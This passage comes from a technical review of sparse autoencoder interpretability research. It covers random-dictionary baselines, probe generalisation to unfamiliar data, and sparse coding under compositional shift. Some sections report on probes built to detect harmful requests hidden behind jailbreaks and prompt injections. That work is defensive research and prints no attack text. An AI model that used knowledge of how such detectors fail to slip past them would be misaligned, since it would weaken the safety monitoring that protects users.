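The two experiments also show how much the results of a synthetic test depend on its assumptions. Changing only the frequencies more than halved TopK's recovery but raised recovery for the others. Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent, whereas features in real models probably correlate and form hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. They call it a lower-bound test because an SAE design that fails when activations really are sums of features is very unlikely to work on a real language model.

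On this benchmark with k = 20, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK did best, with an average cosine of 0.64 between true features and their nearest matches, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK. But *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports average matched cosines from 0.56 to 0.79 for 35 SAEs trained on the same benchmark, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. The two papers compute their averages differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the worst results depend partly on training settings, not on the designs alone.

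### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had a decoder fixed at random values. The second could adjust its decoder vectors, but each vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third had fixed random encoder weights, so training could change only its thresholds and decoder.

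The researchers tested three abilities besides reconstruction. They measured interpretability with detection scoring on 200 latents, using GPT-4o-mini. In sparse probing, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from only one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

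The results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

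According to the abstract, the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The 0.69 on probing comes from the baseline with a fixed decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the 0.73 on editing comes from the one with a nearly fixed decoder, which was worse at probing. Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds per version.

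Some of the small gaps are within measurement noise. Chanin reran the standard benchmarks on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma and estimated that two one-latent probing scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fixed encoder's deficit of 0.08 meets that threshold, but the fixed decoder's deficit of 0.03 does not. Chanin also recommends abandoning two other benchmark scores because both can fall as an SAE trains. One measures the removal of a misleading correlation, and the other measures the disruption of one chosen classifier. Gerasimov and colleagues used both to evaluate their pooled dictionaries, so the small differences they found on them mean little.

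### How random the random dictionaries were

Shi and colleagues point out that every baseline kept some trained parts. This matters most for interpretability and probing, which depend on when a latent fires, because the encoder determines that. Two of the three baselines trained their encoders freely, so the one with a fixed encoder is the better control for these tests. It did clearly worse, keeping only about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing on one-latent probing.

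The nearly fixed decoder's vectors could also move well toward real features. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. By comparison, among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest to a given feature would usually have a cosine below 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. When they required a cosine of at least 0.95 to the random start, which caps the cosine with a real feature at about 0.3, explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68. This result is better evidence for their conclusion than the headline comparison, because passing a test that nearly random directions almost pass is not proof that an SAE has found the model's own features.

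Results from editing latents in other settings are mixed. At the two other layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, every version scored close to 0.5, so the test could not distinguish them. Shi and colleagues cite a contrasting result from Makelov and colleagues, who edited a few latents to try to control which name GPT-2 gives as the recipient of an object. SAEs with a fixed random decoder did markedly worse at this than trained ones. Both experiments test the effects of editing latents, which requires different evidence from testing whether a latent occurs alongside a concept.

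### Where trained features do better

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs learn mostly by making small adjustments to their random starting directions. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's decoder vectors had barely moved, but its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

Repeatability gives a reason to doubt that this describes finished SAEs. If two decoder vectors from different seeds each keep a cosine of 0.8 with their own random starts, their cosine with each other can be at most about 0.36. To pass the usual 0.7 threshold for a match, two vectors that moved equally far must have a cosine of 0.55 or less with their starts. On the same layer of Gemma-2 2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 48% of latents in TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents had such a match in nearly all the other runs. A dictionary that stayed near its random start could not produce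 this result. The comparison is indirect, though, because these SAEs differed in design and trained on twice as much text.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a random-weight GPT-2, latents were less repeatable than those from the trained network, but interpretability scores did not distinguish the two networks, since many of the random network's latents also scored highly. Their low repeatability is slightly puzzling if the SAEs were detecting individual tokens, since the tokens are the same in every run. One possible reason is that each run covered a different selection of tokens, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents.

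Other tests can separate trained SAEs from random ones by checking whether a feature is specific to its label. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of predictions about clinical trials, tested features on passages written to fit their names, then on passages written for the names of other features. On the mismatched passages, SAE features scored 2–4%, while random directions and neurons scored 36–66% because they are active on almost any text. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared latents with human labels of each picture's contents. Its new scores fell sharply for untrained SAEs and random activations. Two existing scores hardly changed, and a third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

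Some researchers now run such controls on their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's activations, then repeated the analysis with one dictionary of random encoder directions, which detected the changes equally well. The paper therefore does not treat the detection as evidence about SAE features, and notes that the control cannot show whether the features that changed were named correctly.

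## Whether features detect their concepts on unfamiliar data

A latent may beat random controls on one collection of text, but a detector, such as one that flags harmful requests to a chatbot, also needs to work on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data. The SAE learns its dictionary from a large body of text, and a researcher then chooses latents using a much smaller set of labelled examples. New inputs can differ from either set of training data. They may be in another language or format, or they may combine familiar concepts in new ways, a case that *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) treats separately.

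### Why a few clean features should generalise

Researchers usually compare a sparse SAE probe, which uses only a few chosen latents, with a linear probe on the whole activation. They call the linear probe "dense" because it can give weight to every number in the activation.

In the March 2025 post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had expected the sparse probe to generalise better. A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training examples: noise, which doesn't recur in new examples from the same source; spurious correlations, which hold throughout that source but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. With enough data a probe stops fitting noise, so its performance on unfamiliar data depends on how much it relies on spurious correlations. A dense probe can pick up many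 faint spurious correlations because it has thousands of weights. A sparse probe uses only a few latents, each standing for one concept, so it should be able to pick up fewer.

The argument depends on the target concept needing only a few latents to express. Suppose a training set's harmful prompts are split equally between weapons, fraud and drugs, each topic has its own latent, and all the harmless prompts but none of the harmful ones contain a question mark. A probe on one topic latent would find only a third of the harmful prompts. A probe on the question-mark latent would classify every training prompt correctly but misclassify harmful prompts that contain a question mark. In this case, restricting the probe to a single latent makes it more likely to use the spurious one.

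Something similar happened in the DeepMind study. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed such formatting differences before running the main comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which could no longer learn those differences.

### Harmful requests behind new jailbreaks

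Smith and colleagues tested whether a probe could recognise that a user wants something harmful, regardless of whether the model complies. They took activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to drop its safeguards. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar test set drew on other collections of prompts and used two jailbreaks and two innocent transformations that never appeared in training. The training set had 4,046 examples and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

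The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set (guessing scores 0.5). SAE probes that used a single latent could not fit even the training data. Those that used about 20 latents did nearly as well as the dense probe on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

One possible explanation was that the SAEs had been trained on the wrong kind of text. DeepMind had trained its public SAEs for this model on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. The team therefore trained new SAEs on real chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but closed only around half of the gap to the dense probe. Reinitialising some latents before fine-tuning, or adding the probe's training prompts to the data, made no clear further difference.

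Since the dense probe scored 0.999, no SAE probe could have beaten it by a meaningful margin. The experiment could show SAEs matching the dense probe or losing to it, and they lost. It also covered only one concept. Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect that several apply:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
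- Its dictionary may lack some of them.
- It may represent spurious cues just as cleanly as real ones, so that sparsity gives no reason to prefer the real ones.

Better training could fix distorted or missing concepts. It would not help if harmful intent is a loose human category that does not match anything simple in the model, though the dense probe's success would then be surprising.

### Adding SAE probes to a set of stronger methods

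Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran most experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

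They asked whether a practitioner who already has good methods would gain anything from SAE probes. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. They kept whichever did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection. Adding a method can lower the test score, because a probe may score best on validation data by luck and then do worse on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

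The researchers expected SAEs to do better where a dense probe is hard to train, so they created four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance, with one class making up as little as 5% of the examples.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Distribution shift, on eight tasks with altered test prompts.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. Validation data would have been misleading for the last two, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. To test distribution shift, they translated prompts into other languages, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. They also used existing harder versions of two language tests. Logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probe under these shifts.

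Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They gave the SAE probes each latent's highest value across a prompt's tokens, and gave the ordinary probes the highest value of each number in the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this suits latents, because a high value anywhere may mean the concept is present, but individual activation numbers probably have no such meaning. When they pooled latents this way on 60 tasks, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

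The same thing happened when the researchers looked for flaws in datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that fires mainly on punctuation separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. This showed that the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But when the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation. Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, probes built on later ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

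These results matter most to someone who has labelled examples and needs a detector. They are weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's concepts, because even a list of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage, as Kantamneni and colleagues concede. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

The DeepMind team described its own probing results as disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. The team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority because of those results combined with this study and other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find realistic tasks on which they beat simple methods. They speculated that the field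 was over-invested in SAEs but kept them as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Three causes of missed detections

An SAE may fail to detect a concept in unfamiliar text because it has no latent for that concept, because the latent misses some cases, or because the SAE reconstructs the activations badly.

Even very large dictionaries often miss concepts. In an example cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them. The training text also affects which concepts an SAE finds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a feature for refusing requests, identified from chat-formatted text, did not carry over to web text.

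O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more variance than DeepMind's general-purpose SAEs of the same size for the same models. They also had latents for specific clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. This is good evidence that a general SAE has too few latents for medicine to cover it well, but it doesn't show that medical latents generalise better, because these SAEs were trained on medical text.

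Even when a latent for a concept exists, it can also miss instances of that concept. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' probing tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after they translated the prompts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the English examples it was based on. The researchers also removed latents that a language model judged spurious, but this recovered little of the lost performance, so spurious latents were not the main problem.

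Latents miss cases even on text much closer to their own examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. In an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 latents with very high interpretability scores. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of real examples, so poor passages do not explain the failures.

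The 6% failure rate comes from an unusually reliable part of the dictionary. Tian and colleagues had excluded 79% of the latents they sampled, either because the latents fired too rarely or because they often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. A low false-alarm rate would not reveal misses either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a detector can successfully exclude unfamiliar inputs and still be poor at finding its concept.

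Absorption causes some misses, as when the latent for words that start with S does not fire on "short". Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that the TopK rule causes others. If k = 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.1 and 1.0, only the first two are active. If a paraphrase changes the values to 3.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the third latent replaces the second, even though the second's pre-activation fell by only 0.1.

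In SAEs trained on GPT-2, the active latents closest to this cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94% of the time, while those farthest from it did so 0.6% of the time. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the share of rare latents that stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though reconstruction improved. A larger k therefore hurts sensitivity as well as repeatability, because it puts the cutoff among weaker pre-activations, which are packed more closely together. Huang and colleagues raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points by adding a training term that keeps latents ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changes. Some dropouts are correct, since a latent for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word.

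Poor reconstruction affects the whole activation. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an SAE on educational web text and measured its explained variance on other material. They then trained a small second SAE for each kind of specialised text to predict the errors of the first, and added the two outputs together:

| Text | Original SAE | With the added SAE |
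|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |

Each added SAE had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. Fine-tuning the whole original SAE on UN debates worked even better on debates, scoring 0.850, but reduced its score on general text to 0.515. The size of the original problem varies a lot. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B explained 0.657 of the variance on Russian text, only slightly less than the 0.672 it explained on general text.

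Poor reconstruction matters for detection only if the lost part contains the concept. Smith and colleagues tested this by training dense probes on SAE reconstructions instead of the real activations. The switch lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on fresh examples from familiar sources, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar set, or 0.039 with the SAEs fine-tuned on chat. The SAEs therefore discarded information about harmful intent that had hardly mattered on familiar prompts.

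The same comparison can help researchers locate a failure. If a dense probe works on unfamiliar activations but not on their reconstructions, the SAE has lost the information. If the probe works on both but the chosen latent does not fire, the latent is missing some examples of the concept. If the concept has no latent of its own, it should already be hard to detect with a single latent on familiar data. These causes can overlap, since lacking a latent for a concept also makes reconstruction worse.

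### Choosing a latent that transfers

Even when a suitable latent exists, researchers may not find it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched a chat version of Gemma 2 for latents that detect whether a question can be answered from the information available. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages and questions. The best single latents were about 80% accurate on new SQuAD questions, compared with 90% for a dense probe.

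The researchers then tested the chosen latents and the dense probe on four other datasets, with uneven results. At layer 31, several of the latents and the dense probe did well on equations, where the unanswerable problems contained an undefined variable. A few latents matched the dense probe on another set of passages and questions. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. The fourth task was to tell whether the model could know a person's age, where the person was either a famous actor or an invented name. The dense probe did badly on this task, and a few latents did better.

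For every dataset, some latent could detect answerability with more than 80% accuracy, but the search on SQuAD often failed to select it. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. The SAE may contain suitable latents that the standard search misses. Or the model may not represent answerability as a single concept, since detecting an undefined variable and failing to recognise a name may have little in common. In either case, high accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to which latent will work on another.

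### Tests in which SAE features did better

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that SAE features improve generalisation in image models. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either a model's original output or the full SAE code for it, and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the original output and then with SAE features:

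| Image model | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

SAE features did better in five of the twelve comparisons and worse in seven. Even for DINOv2, the most favourable case, the loss on artworks outweighs the three gains. Olson and colleagues note that they could not tune the baseline classifiers extensively, which might have raised the baseline scores. The gains on DINOv2 seem to depend on sparsity, because SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about as well as the original output. The results support the claim that SAE features can help with some models and some kinds of shift, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract.

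The most favourable result for language models comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire wanted to find names, addresses and other personal information in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, it trained its probes on artificial messages and then tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes lost much less accuracy between the artificial and real messages than probes on raw activations did, and they also beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

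Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, but it compared several classifiers for each method and also reported that a small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another. Goodfire suggests several reasons its findings differ from earlier ones. The shift from artificial to real messages may have been larger, its SAE was smaller relative to the model's activations, and its probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the data was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, and on English-only data SAE probes had no advantage. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

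*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that the ranking can change with the model. Fomin trained detectors for jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes. The main test grouped 105,000 prompts into 17 datasets and tested detectors on each dataset after training them on the other 16. For Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 in this test, so the near-perfect generalisation in the DeepMind study is not typical of dense probes either.

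The SAE probe for Llama scored 0.838, clearly below the dense probe, but it was more accurate on 9 of the 17 held-out datasets. Almost three quarters of the gap in average accuracy came from one large collection of prompt injections, on which the SAE probe got 26% right and the dense probe 63%. On Gemma 3 27B, a newer model with newer SAEs from DeepMind, the SAE probe had the higher average accuracy, at 76.2% to the dense probe's 68.3%. Part of this difference may come from where the probes' thresholds were set, because accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how well a probe ranks prompts.

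Fomin also measured how much the SAE probes relied on cues specific to one dataset, by checking whether a latent's weight collapsed or changed sign when that dataset was left out of training. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% failed this check for Llama and 44% for Gemma, though these shares depend heavily on the cutoff. Removing the 14 latents that failed for Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents compensated. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 97% accuracy using the SAE code, compared with 86% using raw activations from the same layer. This fits Smith and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs represent spurious cues at least as cleanly as the concepts researchers want to detect.

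## Why new combinations of concepts break the learned code

When a detector fails on a new dataset, the cause is hard to identify because the topic, wording and format have usually all changed at once. A compositional shift, in which every concept is familiar but some occur together for the first time, is narrower and easier to study. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July". Christmas appears with December in most text, so a detector for Christmas could come to rely partly on December without anyone noticing.

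Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues studied such shifts in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, mainly on artificial data in which they knew every concept. They argue that superposition makes linear probes and SAEs fail on new combinations, and that an older, slower form of sparse coding can avoid this failure if it has the right dictionary.

### Represented linearly but not readable linearly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the linear representation hypothesis from the stronger claim that a linear probe can read each concept back out of an activation. They call a concept linearly accessible if one fixed set of weights recovers its value to within a small error ε, whatever other concepts are active.

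Interference makes this demanding. Suppose k other concepts are active and each shifts the reading by ε/k. If all the shifts go the same way, they add up to ε. Keeping every overlap that small takes a number of dimensions that grows roughly with k². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the whole activation can tolerate larger overlaps. For m concepts with k active at once, the required dimensions grow approximately as follows:

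sparse search: k · ln(m/k)

linear reading: (k² / ln k) · ln(m/k)

Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a case with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. A sparse search then needs about 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions, while linear reading needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations of around 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but far too few for linear reading.

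These figures are only illustrative, because the formulas leave out constant factors, which the example sets to 1. Elsewhere the same paper uses a factor of 2 for the sparse search, which would give about 1,840 dimensions. The figure for linear reading also covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up. Vompa shows that if the directions are random and the set of active concepts is fixed in advance, the interference mostly cancels, and the dimensions needed grow with k instead of k². But for errors below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula still gives about 15,000 dimensions in this example, even without noise. Fewer might be enough, since the formula gives a sufficient number and not a minimum.

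Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not significantly increase the number of concepts the probes can read. This matters for SAEs because a ReLU encoder computes each latent with such a probe.

### Three concepts in a plane

The three decoder vectors from the first section are enough to show the failure:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

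Let concept 1 take values z₁ between 0 and 2, and let concepts 2 and 3 take values z₂ and z₃ between 0 and 1. At most two concepts occur together. The task is to raise an alarm when z₁ is above 1. The training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the test data contain only the new pair (1, 3).

Write the activation as (x, y). When concepts 1 and 2 are present, x = z₁ − 0.5z₂ and y = 0.87z₂, so the probe x + 0.58y equals z₁ exactly. It also works on the other training pair, but not on the new one:

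| Concepts present | Probe reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | z₁ | Always correct |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −z₃ | Correctly silent |
| 1 and 3 (test) | z₁ − z₃ | Too low whenever concept 3 is present |

If the values are spread evenly over their ranges, the probe misses half of the cases in which z₁ is above 1 but makes no other errors, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a general formula for this accuracy from the angles between the vectors, and it also gives 75% here. The training data would not have revealed the problem, because concept 3 appeared only when concept 1 was absent.

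Adding the missing pair to the training data would not fix the probe. The weights x − 0.58y give the correct reading for concept 1 when it appears with concept 3, but not when it appears with concept 2. To work in both cases, a linear probe would have to give 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂ and d₃. No linear probe can do this, because the three vectors sum to zero, so their readings must also sum to zero.

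*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general version of this for SAE encoders. If there are more concepts than dimensions and any two can occur together, an encoder with one linear step followed by a ReLU must get some sparse codes wrong. The ReLU sets a negative reading to zero when a concept is absent, but it cannot correct the reading when the concept is present and the same negative amount lowers its value, as in the last row of the table. The theorem is about recovering every possible code exactly, so an encoder can still be right, or nearly right, on most inputs that occur in practice.

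### Solving each activation afresh

An SAE encoder is amortised, which means that training produces one fast mapping that the SAE applies to every activation. Classical sparse coding instead runs a separate search for each activation, holding the dictionary fixed and finding the code that minimises the sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

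Barin-Pacela and colleagues solve the minimisation with FISTA, short for fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. It works as follows:

1. Start with every latent at zero.
2. Rebuild the activation from the current code and subtract the result from the real activation. The difference is the part still unexplained.
3. Compare the unexplained part with every decoder vector. Raise the latents whose vectors match it, and lower those whose vectors point the other way.
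4. Move every latent a little towards zero, and set to zero any that would cross it. This is the step that makes the code sparse.
5. Repeat from step 2, starting slightly further along in the direction of the last change. This momentum is what makes the method fast.

The activation (1.1, −0.69) comes from the new pair with z₁ = 1.5 and z₃ = 0.8. The probe outputs 0.7 and misses the alarm. Running the steps with the true dictionary, a step size of ⅔, no momentum, almost no penalty and no negative values allowed gives the code (0.73, 0, 0.03) after one round. Concept 3 barely registers at first because d₁ points partly away from d₃ and masks it. As the code accounts for more of concept 1, concept 3 becomes easier to detect. The code is (0.99, 0, 0.29) after the second round and (1.48, 0, 0.78) after the tenth, close to the correct (1.5, 0, 0.8).

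The calculation uses only the activation and the dictionary, so it makes no difference whether concepts 1 and 3 have ever occurred together. But it is slow, because FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 rounds per activation, and each round updates the whole code.

A more powerful encoder is faster but lacks the same advantage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder of a three-concept SAE. The SAE then recovered the training pairs almost perfectly, but on the new pair it assigned every point to a combination from the training data. The extra layer removed the obstacle O'Neill and colleagues described, since the encoder was no longer a single linear step, but it could not supply information about a combination missing from the training data.

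O'Neill and colleagues dispute Bricken and colleagues' case for a weak encoder. They argue that many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation produce the activations, so a one-step encoder is too limited to represent what the model can do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can run iterative sparse decoding, but adds that nobody knows how much language models use this ability.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

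The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 artificial concepts, usually with ten active in each activation. A classifier had to predict from the recovered code whether concept 1 was above a threshold. Concept 1 occurred only alongside concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside concepts from the second half in the test.

FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. The average correlation between its codes and the true concept values was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task, even with 10,000 concepts.

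In practice nobody has the true dictionary. The researchers' alternative, DL-FISTA, learns one by repeatedly running FISTA with the current dictionary and then adjusting the dictionary to rebuild the activations better. With up to 500 concepts, it was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. It did worse with more concepts. At 10,000, its codes had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true values, and it was less accurate than the probe. It did about as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones, which suggests that the problem was in learning the dictionary rather than in generalising.

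SAE codes had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, and more data did not help them much. With 100 concepts, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 examples raised DL-FISTA's correlation with the true values from about 0.5 to 0.98. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse as the training set grew.

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was responsible, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference in the main comparison, where the correlation stayed between 0.15 and 0.4 with either method, while DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. At 5,000 concepts, tuning the sparsity penalty raised the correlation for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA achieved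 with the true dictionary.

This happens because the learned dictionary does not contain the concepts' true directions, so no search over it can recover the right concepts. At 5,000 concepts, the learned vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions, and correcting the vectors' lengths made no difference. The SAEs were just as poor at choosing which latents to activate. Ten concepts were active in each activation, but a ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number but was correct only about 3% of the time.

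TopK SAEs with 100 concepts are an exception, because their dictionary was good and the encoder was the weak part. Their decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the latents they activated were correct. When FISTA computed codes with this dictionary, their correlation with the true values on new combinations was 0.87, about twice the level at which the TopK SAEs' own codes had stopped improving in the experiment on training data.

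Different versions of the paper give different causes for the failure. The abstract in the UAI proceedings says that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that solving for each activation's code separately helps substantially, even with an SAE's dictionary. The ICML workshop abstract calls the failure "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem". The full text, corrected after publication, also attributes the failure to dictionary learning, but its appendix reports that replacing the encoder consistently improves on the SAE's own codes, most of all on new combinations.

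The experiments suggest that the dictionary is the main bottleneck, at least at the sizes that matter for language models. A better encoder helps when the dictionary is nearly correct, but the dictionary was not close to correct at 5,000 concepts. This conclusion is less certain for TopK than for the other designs because one figure caption in the paper gives TopK dictionaries a cosine similarity above 0.9 at every size, which contradicts the main text.

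O'Neill and colleagues' own experiments fit this reading. They used 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time, and tested on the same kinds of combination as in training. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer recovered the codes nearly 10% better than a standard one, and optimising each code separately did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, optimising the codes of an already trained SAE helped little, but full sparse coding, which optimises the codes while learning the dictionary, did more than 10% better. Slower inference may therefore be most valuable during training, where it can improve the dictionary.

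### What happens in language models

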